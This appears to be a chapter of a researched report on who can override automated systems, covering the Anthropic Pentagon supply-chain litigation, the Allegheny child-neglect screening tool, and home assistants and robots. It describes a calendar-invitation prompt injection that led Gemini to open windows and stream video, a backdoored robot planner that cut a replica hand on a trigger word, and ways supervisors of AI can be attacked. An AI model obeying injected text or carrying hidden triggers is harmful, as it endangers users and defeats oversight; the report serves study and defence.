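The department tests each model by giving it prompts that resemble real tasks and comparing the answers with those of earlier models and of people. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests. They should be good at finding ordinary refusals. If a model declined one in 200 requests of a certain kind, the chance that 1,000 test prompts of that kind would all succeed is

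(1 − 0.005)<sup>1,000</sup> ≈ 0.007,

or less than 1 per cent. If it declined one in 100,000, the same test would have only about a 1 per cent chance of catching it.

Deliberate concealment is harder to detect. A developer could in principle train a model to behave normally until a prompt contains a particular code name, as VillainNet hid a trigger in a network that reads road signs. Testers would not see the change unless they typed the code name, so the department is right that testing cannot prove a model free of sabotage. Judge Lin relied on the narrower point that the government had offered no evidence that its existing tests would miss a vulnerability introduced by Anthropic. The government also did not claim that its audit of the installed technology had found any tampering.

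The difficulty applies to every supplier of such models. The government conceded in California that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" AI. A competitor that accepted all lawful uses would also have to train its model, and the department would have to test it in the same way. Anthropic is a special risk only if it is more likely than its competitors to abuse the opportunity.

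The two sides draw opposite conclusions from Anthropic's conduct. The department believes that a company that puts its own judgement above the military's in a negotiation might do so again in secret. Anthropic's supporters can reply that a supplier planning sabotage would be unlikely to announce its objections first or offer to help install a competitor's product. No test of the model could settle the disagreement, because it is about the company's intentions. The government's lawyers also framed it this way, telling Judge Lin that the department could not "trust Anthropic to ensure the integrity of its models".

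### Judge Lin's ruling for Anthropic

Judge Lin provisionally blocked the government's actions on 26 March and gave her final judgment on 27 August. Section 3252 covers the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage a national security system, plant a harmful function in it or otherwise subvert it. She read this as covering covert acts and hacking, and in her view a supplier does not become an adversary by arguing openly over contract terms.

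She also found that the department had skipped required steps. By law, Hegseth had to consider less intrusive measures and explain to Congress why they would not work, but the record contained no such discussion. The department's rules required a risk assessment from its under secretary for intelligence. Michael had written it instead, while he was negotiating the contract.

She also held that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism. Trump and Hegseth had attacked the company's ideology when they announced the measures, and Michael's memo listed Anthropic's dealings with the press among the reasons its risk level had risen. She held that the government had violated the Fifth Amendment as well, by giving Anthropic no chance to respond beforehand. Given that chance, the company could have corrected the mistaken belief that it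 had access to deployed models.

The government's other conduct made her doubt that it feared sabotage. Hegseth had threatened to treat Anthropic as essential to national security only days before he declared it a danger. After that, officials had discussed working with the company on Mythos, a newer model. The government conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's order that contractors end all business with Anthropic.

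Anthropic lost on some points. Judge Lin rejected its claim that Trump's order violated the separation of powers and ruled for several agencies that had taken no final action. She left the department free to use ordinary procurement procedures to stop buying Claude. She did not decide whether the two limits were wise, and the designation under § 4713 was not before her.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling for the government

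The D.C. Circuit had been less sympathetic from the start, declining on 8 April to suspend the § 4713 designation while the case continued. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed the financial harm to one company against the prospect of courts managing how the department obtains AI during a war. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas said the concern remained that the model was "still unpredictable", and Judge Neomi Rao called it a "fundamental black box".

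On 25 September the court ruled 2–1 for the government in case No. 26-1049, in an opinion written by Katsas and joined by Rao. Section 4713 covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function to it, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority read "manipulate" as requiring no bad motive. In the majority's view, Anthropic manipulates Claude's design and operation by training restrictions into it.

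Katsas wrote that he had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (Associated Press, *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). The majority also relied on Claude's past refusals and the disagreement over the overseas operation. Katsas concluded that the department could reasonably worry that a "critical defense system" might "fail to engage" when needed.

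The majority also rejected the constitutional claims. It found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the department considered essential, rather than for the company's views on AI policy. It also found that the department had promptly told Anthropic its reasons and given it a chance to contest them.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the majority had stretched a law that Congress wrote to protect government systems from threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries. Under the ruling, she wrote, a contractor must "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". She did not believe Congress meant the law to apply to an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products.

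| | Judge Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Is a bad motive required? | Yes | No |
| Retaliation for speech? | Yes | No |
| Adequate chance to respond? | No | Yes |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld |

The statutes' wording explains much of the difference between the two rulings, and the majority said it had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's conclusions. The courts' findings on free speech are harder to reconcile, since both cases arose from the same dispute. But Judge Lin was also ruling on Trump's order to every agency and on Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings, which went far beyond the department's own supply chain.

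The majority's reading of "manipulate" could apply to every AI developer, because they all decide in training what their models will and won't do. To exclude a developer, the Secretary must also find that removing its product is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. How much this protects developers depends on how closely courts examine those findings, and in this case the majority accepted Hegseth's.

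According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the court found it enough for its ruling that Anthropic trained Claude and could in theory supply updates. The ruling did not depend on the company being able to reach a deployed model, and the court did not find that Anthropic had sabotaged anything or planned to. It was not for either court to decide whether Claude could safely control a weapon, which was the question behind one of the two limits.

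### Anthropic's request for a rehearing

The D.C. Circuit's decision lets the department keep removing Claude and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department. It does not bar Anthropic's products from the rest of the federal government.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the court to rehear the case, either with the same three judges or with the full court. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* describes the company's four main arguments. Anthropic says the ruling extends a law aimed at hostile foreign actors to almost any government contractor, and that Hegseth bypassed the statute's rules on notice and response. It also says the ruling conflicts with earlier due-process decisions and ignores evidence of retaliation.

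Leon Panetta, a former CIA director, supported the request, as did other former national security officials and Catholic theologians (Foretek, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*, 2026). A Trump-aligned think tank opposed it, citing Anthropic's own warnings about the dangers of advanced AI (Foretek, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*, 2026). On 18 November the government argued that the case raised no legal question broad enough to need the full court (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

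Two days later the request was still pending. Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

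## Decisions about children and the home

In child protection and in the home, the people who rely on a system are often not the ones it could hurt most. The US military can test Claude before relying on it and can refuse an update, but parents reported to a child-protection hotline have no such choice about the software that scores them. At home, adults may choose a voice assistant or a robot, but their children and elderly relatives have to live with it too.

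### What the Allegheny tool predicts

In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, began using a statistical model to help its hotline staff decide which reports of possible child neglect to investigate. Staff can do lasting harm by leaving a child with someone who goes on to injure her, or by starting an investigation that puts her in foster care for no good reason.

The model, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, uses county records such as earlier reports about the family, criminal cases and use of public services. The county's human services department says the tool estimates how likely a judge is to order a child's removal from home within two years of the call (Allegheny County DHS, 2024). The first version also predicted whether somebody would report the child again. The county dropped that prediction because a repeat report does not necessarily involve serious abuse.

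*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes how the original version turned its estimates into a score from 1 to 20. Each score covered a twentieth of the cases, ranked by risk, so a 20 meant that a case was among the riskiest 5 per cent, not that it had a particular chance of ending in removal. A report about several children got the highest of their scores.

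Today the call worker sees the score, except in two cases. If the score is 18 or more and the household includes a child under 16, the screen shows "high-risk protocol" instead, and the software defaults to an investigation. If the score is 12 or less and all the children are at least seven, it shows "low-risk protocol" and defaults to no investigation. Supervisors can depart from either default, and the county says they regularly do. It also says that investigators and later caseworkers never see the score. The law requires staff to investigate some reports, such as those of sexual abuse, whatever the tool predicts.

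Before 2016 the county's staff had the records but no efficient way to read them all. They investigated almost half of the cases that the model rates as lowest-risk and dismissed a quarter of those it rates as highest-risk. This comparison assumes the model ranks families correctly, which is part of what critics dispute. In California, researchers compared a similar model with the checklist that caseworkers already used. Of the 7 per cent of children whom the model rated highest, 74.9 per cent went into foster care, compared with 50.3 per cent of an equally large group that the checklist rated highest.

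### A fault that produced wrong scores

For part of the tool's first 17 months, some of its scores were wrong because of a fault, not an attack. Some database queries returned zero instead of facts about a family's history. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores and checked whether call workers had followed the wrong ones. The fault gave them a rare natural experiment, since an ethics board would probably not let researchers mislead hotline staff on purpose.

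The researchers left out reports with no score, reports that the law required staff to investigate, and reports about families already under investigation, which left 11,802 reports. They first checked whether workers used the tool at all. After the tool was introduced, the share of reports investigated stayed at about 45 per cent overall, but it rose from 58 to 71 per cent among reports whose correct score for removal was 18 or more.

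At the time, the software labelled such reports "mandatory" investigations, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss one. Because of the fault, some reports got the label by mistake and others that should have had it did not.

| What the worker saw | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| "Mandatory" label, all reports | 66% |
| "Mandatory" label, shown by mistake | 57% |
| Score of 11–15, correct score higher | almost 60% |
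| Score of 11–15, other reports | around 30% |

If workers had followed the screen blindly, the two rates in each pair would have been about the same. The difference is especially large for scores that were too low. When workers sent investigators to families with those scores, the investigators opened a case more than half the time, compared with 15 per cent for the other reports in the same band. If the investigators did not see the scores, as the county says, this is a fairly independent sign that the workers had spotted real problems.

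Workers were much worse at correcting scores that were too high. They seemed to adjust for them only in the highest band, and even there they investigated 57 per cent of the families wrongly labelled "mandatory". Most errors were small, so many of these families probably had correct scores just below 18, and staff might have investigated some of them anyway.

The workers had advantages that people checking a machine often lack. They had heard the call, could still look up the correct history in the county's records, and had learned the job before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues also note that earlier research found over-reliance mainly in diagnosis and monitoring, while people tend to distrust predictions of behaviour. That difference may help explain why the call workers did better than the radiologists who accepted wrong suggestions about mammograms.

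The study examined past decisions, so the researchers could not vary one condition at a time to find out which advantage mattered. The "correct" score was only the model's estimate, and some facts, such as who was suspected of the neglect, had changed between the call and when the researchers recalculated the score. The researchers thought these changes mattered less than the faulty queries.

### What somebody could do with a tampered score

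If an attacker changed only the score on the screen, the call worker could check it against the records, as with the fault. An attacker who changed the records would get past much of that check, because the false history would match the false score. The attacker could also choose a particular family and a plausible story, whereas the fault's errors did not target anyone.

Outsiders may be able to manipulate a family's score without hacking the model. Earlier reports are among its inputs, so an angry former partner who keeps phoning the hotline with false allegations could raise the score. These calls are also deceptive input. People made them before the software existed, but the model may give old allegations a weight that the call worker cannot see.

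Evidence from 2016 and 2017 suggests that it would be easier to send investigators to an innocent family than to hide a dangerous one. Hiding a dangerous family may have become easier since then. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe a default only for high scores, but low scores can now have a default too, and newer workers may never have done the job without the tool.

The county can also change the outcome without altering the model. If reports were spread evenly across the 20 scores, lowering the high-risk threshold from 18 to 17 would classify a third more of them as high-risk. The county may have a good reason for such a change, but a family would have no way of knowing that the new threshold had decided their case.

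### Objections to scoring families

Many critics object that the model learns from what the authorities did in the past. In ABA Journal's *Does artificial intelligence discriminate in child neglect case assessments?*, Sarah Morris, a lawyer who works with an office representing parents in Colorado, calls this a feedback loop. If judges were too quick to take children from poor families, the model will treat signs of poverty as signs of danger. The county can reply that investigators decide without the score, but they see only the families that a call worker has sent them to.

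The county has a better answer on racial bias. It says that after the tool arrived, the gap between the shares of Black and white children investigated fell from 10.6 to 1.8 percentage points among the highest-risk reports. Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2023), which summarises research the county commissioned, also found smaller racial differences. In a randomised trial of a similar tool in Larimer County, Colorado, the gap in investigations halved. De-Arteaga and colleagues, using only the early data, found no significant change in the disparities. These results make it hard to argue that the tool has made the disparities worse, though they do not prove that it judges either group correctly.

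The county has a harder time answering criticism about disability. According to Youth Today, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) found that having used county mental-health or other behavioural services could raise a person's score by as much as three points, enough to turn a 15 into an 18. A parent who pays a private therapist may leave no such record. Robyn Powell, a law professor, argues that US disability law forbids screening criteria of this kind. Emily Putnam-Hornstein, who helped create the tool, replies that mental health and drug use are real risk factors and that she knows of no child-welfare risk assessment, on paper or computer, that ignores them. If she is right, going back to a paper checklist would not remove the problem.

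Andrew and Lauren Hackney, who both have disabilities, took their seven-month-old daughter to hospital in 2021 because she was dehydrated. She recovered, but the county took her into custody. Their lawyer, Robin Frank, says a caseworker later told them, "The machine has labeled you as high-risk." That account contradicts the county's statement that caseworkers never see the score. The parents could not easily find out what had happened; an ACLU lawyer says she knows of no agency that tells families their scores. About two years later, the Hackneys were still waiting to get their daughter back.

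WESA (2023), a Pittsburgh radio station, reported that several people filed civil rights complaints about the tool in autumn 2022. Frank says the Justice Department opened an investigation in February 2023, though the department declined to comment. PMC Intelligence Desk (2026), an advocacy newsletter, claims in *The Number That Knocks* that the inquiry had produced no public findings by July 2026.

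### From one county to whole states

The county still uses the tool, according to the Allegheny County DHS web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*. But Oregon replaced a tool inspired by Allegheny's with a more conventional method, as PBS's *Oregon dropping AI tool used to help decide child abuse cases* reports.

The federal government now wants more states to try such tools, and in May 2026 the Administration for Children and Families (ACF) offered $6 million for pilots. ACF (2026) argues that predictions can keep low-risk families out of the system and get help to children in danger sooner. It has since chosen ten jurisdictions, including Oklahoma, which expected to start a three-year pilot on 30 September, according to Tulsa Today's *OKDHS Secures $600K Federal Grant* (2026). Oklahoma says the technology will support its staff rather than replace them. In a statewide system, however,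 one faulty query like Allegheny's could give wrong scores to families in every county at once.

### Calendar invitations that operated a home

Google's Gemini assistant can read a user's email and calendar and operate connected devices in the home. Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) showed in *Invitation Is All You Need!* how a stranger could exploit that combination. The attacker sends an ordinary-looking calendar invitation containing text meant for the assistant. When the user later asks about her meetings, the assistant reads the invitation and may treat the text as an order from her.

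The researchers used this kind of attack to open windows and switch on a boiler. Their 14 scenarios, some of which used emails or shared documents, also included deleting appointments, sending out private messages and streaming video of the user. They ran the tests only on their own accounts. The models they attacked are now old, but the weakness came from letting one assistant both read strangers' messages and control the house.

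Nassi and colleagues rated the danger by adapting ISO/SAE 21434, the cybersecurity standard for cars. They scored the possible damage to the user's money, daily life, safety and privacy, and used the highest of the four scores. Secretly filming someone can therefore count as critical even if nobody is physically hurt.

They also rated how practical each attack was by averaging six scores from 0 to 3, with higher scores for easier attacks. Suppose an attack gets the top score for equipment, skill, timing and preparation, but a 2 for needing the victim's email address and another 2 for needing her to ask a routine question. Its average is

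(3 + 3 + 3 + 3 + 2 + 2) ÷ 6 ≈ 2.7,

which the researchers' scale calls "very likely". As with the car standard, this describes how easy an attack would be, and not how often anyone will try it. The researchers rated 73 per cent of the threats as high to critical.

Nassi and colleagues reported the techniques to Google in February 2025. In its reply for the paper, Google called them "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed all 14. But it treated the problem as a priority and added stricter checks on web links, software to detect injected instructions, and more requests for the user to confirm sensitive actions. The researchers judged that such measures could reduce the risks to between very low and medium. A confirmation step, like Utah's drug list, doesn't rely on the model's judgement, but it works only if the user reads the request before approving it.

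### A robot with a hidden trigger

A household robot that uses a language model can do more damage than a smart boiler. *How AI can hijack robots to attack users* (Van Wonderen, 2026) describes how researchers at Binghamton University in New York tested what might happen if someone had tampered with the model before the robot's maker installed it. They trained a model to plan normally until a request contained a trigger word. When they asked the robot to cut an apple and included the word, it cut a replica hand instead.

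This attack is harder than sending an invitation because the attacker would need access to the model and a way to get the trigger into a request. Adnan Siraj Rakin, one of the researchers, says many robotics companies do not train their own language models, which could give an outside supplier the opportunity to attack.

The team's proposed defence, PROTEA, uses a language model to check the robot's plan before it acts. PROTEA tracks objects from one step to the next, because steps that look harmless separately may be dangerous together. For example, putting medicine in a cardboard box is fine unless the robot later throws the box away. PROTEA could catch a plan that has gone wrong for any reason, including an unintended error. But if the planner and the checker came from the same compromised supplier, the trigger might affect both. A blade guard or a limit on the arm's force would not depend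 on either model.

### Robots that company staff can operate

Some home robots allow an employee of the manufacturer to take over when the software can't complete a task. In October 2025, the manufacturer 1X began taking orders for NEO, a humanoid robot for household chores. For tasks NEO had not learned, 1X offered sessions in which an employee would guide the robot remotely, seeing the home through its cameras. 1X said owners would have to approve these sessions and could put parts of the home off limits.

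A human operator may well be safer than unproven software around a hot stove. But an employee who misuses the remote link, or an intruder who steals the employee's login, can see through the robot's camera and move its hands inside the house. Much of this risk depends on whether the robot checks for the owner's approval. If it blocks connections without that approval, a break-in at the company may not be enough to take control. If the company's server merely records that the owner agreed, an intruder there might be able to forge that record.

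People have already hijacked simpler home robots. In May 2024 strangers took over Ecovacs robot vacuum cleaners in several American cities and used one to shout racist abuse at a family in Minnesota. The vacuum could do little physical harm, but its camera and speaker were enough to frighten people.

Private images from the home can also leak without anyone hacking a device. In 2020 contractors labelling pictures from test versions of the Roomba vacuum shared some of them online, including one of a woman on the toilet. The maker, iRobot, said the people testing the robots had agreed to send it recordings.

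### People who did not choose the system

A tester can agree to have her living room recorded, but her children live there too. Parents cannot raise children without making many risky choices for them. A seven-year-old whose parents put her on an automated insulin pump bears the risk, but she also gets most of the benefit. A robot that saves parents an hour of housework may give their child very little in return for the risk of an accident or a stranger watching her, and in that case the parents need a better reason than convenience to use it.

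An adult who can no longer decide for herself is in a different position from a child, because she once had her own views. A son who installs a camera robot for his mother with dementia might ask what she would have wanted, as well as what keeps her safe. She may have valued her privacy more than he does. But without the robot she might have to leave her home, which she might have hated more than being watched.

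Dependants are also ill-equipped to act as the fallback. Google's confirmation request protects an adult who understands it, but a four-year-old may say yes to anything. An open fifth-floor window that is a nuisance to the owner could kill a toddler. The scale that Nassi and colleagues used would not capture this difference, because it rates harm to the user. For a home with dependants, the designer could let the assistant close windows but not open them, or require an adult to press a button beside the window.

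The county cannot let parents opt out of the hotline tool as they might opt out of a robot, because a child may need an investigation that her parents would refuse. It could instead let them see the score, correct false records and challenge the decision with a lawyer's help.

### Harm that no accident rate records

Someone who watches a family through a robot's camera may leave no sign, whereas a car crash leaves a damaged car and usually a report. The company could keep a log of who connected and when, and let the owner read it, but an intruder with enough control might delete the entry. A shutter over the lens would give better protection because the family can see that it is closed.

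Separations leave more records, but the records do not show which separations were mistakes. United Family Advocates (2026), a coalition that wants fewer removals, says child protective services investigate more than two million US families each year and that most investigations find no abuse or neglect. An investigation that finds neither may still have been reasonable, since staff have to decide whether to investigate before they know the answer, but these figures mean that many families are investigated without anyone concluding that a child was in danger.

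Counties could publish how often this happens, how many children they remove and later return, and how long each child was away. Those figures would still not settle whether a particular removal was right, because nobody can observe what would have happened if the child had stayed at home. The same problem affects the Allegheny model, because if a judge orders an unnecessary removal, a high score for that family still counts as a correct prediction.

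## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Allegheny County cannot tell which removals were mistakes, and in most of the seven cases nobody can be sure how often an outsider has overridden the system. The last column of this table counts only overrides carried out against unwilling people, so it leaves out researchers' demonstrations.

| Case | Who could override | By which route | How many people one act can reach | What fallback remains | Malicious override documented? |
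|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connected cars | Intruders, makers, suppliers | Intrusion, misleading signs, tampering, updates | One car with a sign; about 1.4 million cars through a shared flaw | The driver, if the brakes and steering still respond | None confirmed |
| Driverless taxis | The company and its remote staff, intruders, governments | Provider control, intrusion, compulsion | A whole fleet; 100 or more cars stopped in Wuhan | The car pulls over, or the passenger gets out | None known; Baidu has not published the cause in Wuhan |
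| Airliners | People on board; with Boeing's proposed autopilot, also ground staff and intruders | Cockpit controls, remote command | Everyone on board; many aircraft through a ground network | The pilots, unless someone has locked them out | Yes, by the Germanwings co-pilot; none known by remote link |
| Pacemakers and insulin pumps | People nearby, makers | Intrusion, false sensor readings, updates | Usually one patient; 465,000 with one pacemaker update | A preset insulin rate, hospital care | None known in an implant or pump |
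| AI prescription renewals | Intruders, Doctronic | Deceptive input, changed instructions, altered hardware | One patient per conversation; every patient through the model | The drug list, a doctor, an emergency refill | None known |
| Military use of Claude | Anthropic | Trained-in refusals, tampering before delivery | Every unit using the same version | The previous version, another supplier | None; neither court found sabotage |
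| Children and the home | False callers and the county; strangers, makers and suppliers | False reports, changed thresholds; prompt injection, remote operation | One family or home; a whole county or product line through shared software | The call worker's own search of the records; physical limits on a device | Yes, with robot vacuums in 2024; no known attack on the hotline tool |

In the two documented cases, the Germanwings co-pilot was entitled to be in the cockpit, and the strangers who hijacked the vacuums used one to shout abuse. Neither was the sophisticated attack on a vehicle or implant that people usually fear. "None" is stronger evidence in some rows than in others. NHTSA investigated 30 suspicious reports about the recalled cars, whereas Utah's prescription service is less than a year old and doctors have had to authorise every renewal.

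### One channel for attack and repair

The attackers reached the Jeep through Sprint's network, and Sprint then used the same network to shut intruders out. *Autonomous Vehicle Security* (2024) describes a similar attack on Tesla's Model S. The car automatically joined a wireless network named "Tesla Guest", and the people running that network got in through the car's browser. Tesla closed the hole with a wireless update. Abbott could not update its pacemakers wirelessly, so patients had to visit a clinic.

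An update channel needs privileged access to a car's internal network and computers, as *Contextualizing Security and Privacy of Software-Defined Vehicles* (2024) points out, and this access makes it useful to attackers. *Advancing Security in Software-Defined Vehicles* (2025) calls wireless updates the most critical security challenge for software-defined cars, because one corrupted update could compromise millions of them at once. The car maker also shares the work with parts suppliers, phone companies and cloud providers, each of which may use different security protocols.

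Checking signatures on updates doesn't stop an attacker from installing an old version with a known flaw. Suppose version 8 of the brake software fixes a flaw in version 7. Version 7 still carries the maker's genuine signature, so an attacker could send it to a car that checks only signatures and then exploit the flaw. The car could refuse any version older than the one it has, but if version 8 turned out to be worse, the maker would have to release the old code again as version 9.

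Human supervision can likewise be used to correct an AI system or to attack it. *Secure human oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) treats the people who supervise an AI system, and the software they use, as targets in their own right. An attacker can use a supervisor's stolen login to give orders that look legitimate, flood the supervisors' network to keep them from intervening, or bribe or threaten them. Removing the supervisors would prevent these attacks, but then nobody could step in when the system went wrong by itself.

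The more often a company needs the channel, the more it loses by removing it. Waymo's remote staff regularly respond to requests for help from its cars, and without the link some cars would stay stuck in the road. An airliner with a working crew can land without anyone on the ground taking control, so the only loss from leaving out Boeing's link is the chance that it might prevent a rare disaster.

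### Reach and ease of attack

Security ratings tend to concentrate on how easy an attack is, but the number of people it can reach often matters more. Suppose ten people a year each manage to break into one car. Suppose there is also a one in 10,000 chance each year that someone corrupts an update for 1.4 million cars. The harder attack affects an average of

1,400,000 × 0.0001 = 140 cars a year,

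or 14 times as many as the easier one. In almost every year, though, it affects none, so a regulator who looked only at past incidents would probably worry about the wrong attack.

Reach also affects who would want to attack. An attack on one insulin pump usually appeals only to someone who wants to hurt that patient, whereas control over a whole fleet could interest a government at war or a gang that wants a ransom. Experts surveyed for *Contextualizing Security and Privacy of Software-Defined Vehicles* considered criminals and states the most significant threats, and activists the least relevant.

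The scale that Nassi and colleagues used for home assistants would not reflect this difference. It rates the damage to a user, so an attack that opened the windows of 100,000 homes could get the same damage score as one that opened the windows of a single home.

How many systems one attack can affect matters less to a single passenger than to a city. Someone with powerful enemies, such as Dick Cheney, may reasonably care more about how easy an attack is to carry out.

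### What a human check needs

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets four conditions for a person to reduce the risk from an automated system. She must be able to change what happens, know enough about the situation, control her own actions, and want to prevent the harm. The aircraft cases include a failure of each. The Ethiopian Airlines pilots could not turn the manual trim wheel against the force of the air on the tail. The Lion Air crew's manuals did not mention MCAS. The F-16 student was unconscious, and the Germanwings co-pilot wanted to crash.

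In practice, the usual problem was that people lacked information independent of the system. Allegheny's call workers had their own sources and caught many scores that were too low, whereas Utah's reviewing doctors saw only what the chatbot had gathered. But independent information is not enough, since the radiologists could see the mammogram and still often accepted a wrong rating.

People also need time to use what they know. Lion Air's pilots had only seconds between one push from MCAS and the next, and an officer using Claude during an attack might not have much longer. One way to help is to save people's attention for the cases that need it. Sterz and colleagues describe a method in which the machine produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one with at least a chosen probability. The machine acts on the answer if there is only one, and a person chooses if there are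 several. This made decisions more accurate on certain tasks. It would do little against an attack that made the machine produce a single wrong answer, because the machine would never pass that case to a person.

Sterz and colleagues consider the evidence on human oversight in general to be mixed. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, a practitioner complains that too many people see oversight as "a panacea" and stop worrying once somebody is checking the AI.

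### What the standards leave unmeasured

The car and aircraft standards set numerical limits for some accidental failures, but they and the medical standards leave engineers to judge how likely an attack is. All three barely cover provider control, because they count the maker's own commands as authorised.

Yet provider control should be easier to measure than attacks, because a company can count its own commands. It could report how often it stops or restricts its customers' devices, how many devices one employee can reach, and how many people must approve a command sent to every device. The driverless-car companies would not tell Senator Markey how often their cars need remote help, which is a simpler figure than these.

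### Articles 14 and 15 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is meant to let the right people override a high-risk AI system while keeping others from doing so. Under Article 14, set out on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people who oversee such a system must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to interrupt it with a "stop" button or something similar that halts it "in a safe state". A taxi stopped in the middle lane of a ring road is very unlikely to meet that requirement.

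According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, high-risk systems must resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, this protection must cover poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes. The article also mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to make a system robust.

The two articles are compatible, but together they call for a stop control that works immediately for the right person and never for anyone else. A physical button inside a locked control room comes close. A remote command needs a login, which a supervisor may mistype in an emergency and an attacker may steal.

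Neither article does much to protect people from the provider. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, chooses who oversees it, so a taxi company could give the stop control to its remote staff and not to the passenger. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a preprint on penalties and oversight, notes that Article 14 requires that a human be able to override the system, but not that the human be present. A provider sending its own update is also not an unauthorised third party under Article 15.

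The Act does restrict some updates in another way. A change counts as a "substantial modification" and may require a new assessment if it was not in the plan covered by the original assessment and it affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. A provider that wanted more freedom could include more changes in its original plan.

Methods of measurement are also unfinished. Article 15 requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks for accuracy, robustness and "other relevant performance metrics", but doesn't name cybersecurity. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) discusses the difficulty of applying the article and is intended to help fill the gap between legal terms and research.

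Companies do not have to comply with either article yet. The original date was 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force six days earlier and postponed it, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) explains. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* page gives the current dates:

- 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as border control and law enforcement
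- 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products, which Annex I covers

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that systems already on the market before these dates are exempt from the new duties unless their design changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, until late 2027 only contracts can determine whether a human fallback is real.

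Most of the seven cases arose in the United States or China. In Europe, the Act would treat similar systems very differently depending on their use. It would apply directly to high-risk AI in medical devices, though the Commission may relax duties that medical-device law already covers equally well. For cars, the Commission only has to take the requirements "into account" when it writes the sector's own rules. The Act excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Annex III lists public-service systems that decide eligibility for benefits or rank emergency calls, but not ones that screen reports of child neglect. A family using AI privately at home has no duties as a deployer.

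### When reliance looked reasonable

Relying on a system looked more reasonable when a remote command could do only a few things. Waymo's remote staff can only answer queries from its cars, whereas Tesla's can drive its cars. Utah's drug list similarly limits what a tricked chatbot can do.

A safe local fallback also made a large difference. If OpenAPS loses its connection, the insulin pump soon returns to the patient's usual rate by itself. *Safeguarding connected autonomous vehicle communication* (2025) similarly recommends that cars be able to operate safely even if an update fails or an attacker has corrupted it.

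The person at risk should hold a stop control if she can use it safely. F-16 pilots can interrupt Auto GCAS, and one passenger in Wuhan opened the door and left. This works less well when the person with the control could kill others, as in the Germanwings crash, or is a toddler in a home with a voice assistant.

The pacemaker update shows the value of staging. Clinics updated patients one at a time, so a dangerous version would probably have come to light before it reached everyone. Suppose the first batch was 1 per cent of the 465,000 devices, or 4,650. If the update disabled one device in 1,000, the chance of at least one failure in that batch would be

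1 − 0.999<sup>4,650</sup> ≈ 0.99.

For a fault that disabled one in 33,000, as in the FDA's warning, the chance would be only about 13 per cent. Staging would also miss a hidden trigger that nobody had yet used, and it leaves the last patients exposed for longer to the flaw the update repairs.

Using different suppliers can keep one failure from stopping everything. When Baidu suspended its service in Wuhan, Pony AI and WeRide said they were operating normally elsewhere. But the alternative has to be ready in advance. The Department of War had six months to phase out Claude, but a phase-out period would not help an officer who lost access during an operation. Different suppliers can also make the same mistakes, as Knight and Leveson found with their 27 programs.

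Finally, people need to know who holds control. In the Claude litigation, Anthropic explained who could reach a deployed model, and the government narrowed its argument from sudden shutdowns to changes hidden in new versions. The department could then concentrate its testing on those versions. By contrast, according to their lawyer, the Hackneys learned of their score only when a caseworker mentioned it, and by then the county had taken their daughter.

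## Weighing the risk of override against human error

A city deciding whether to allow a fleet of driverless taxis needs to know more than who controls it. Waymo's cars probably prevent dozens of serious crashes a year, but somebody who took over the whole fleet might cause hundreds in one evening. Nobody knows how often that would happen, but we can work out how often it would have to happen for the taxis to do more harm than good.

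### The break-even frequency

Let b be the number of harms the system avoids each year in ordinary operation, compared with people making the same decisions. Let f be the number of successful harmful overrides a year, and h the average harm each one does. Relying on the system lowers the expected harm when

b > f × h,

so the break-even frequency is b ÷ h. The harms on both sides have to be of the same kind, such as crashes that kill or seriously injure someone. Helpful overrides, like ordering a car with bad brakes to pull over, belong in b.

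Over 271.3 million miles, Waymo counts 55 fewer serious crashes than human drivers would have had. At 4 million miles a week, its cars drive about 208 million miles a year, so

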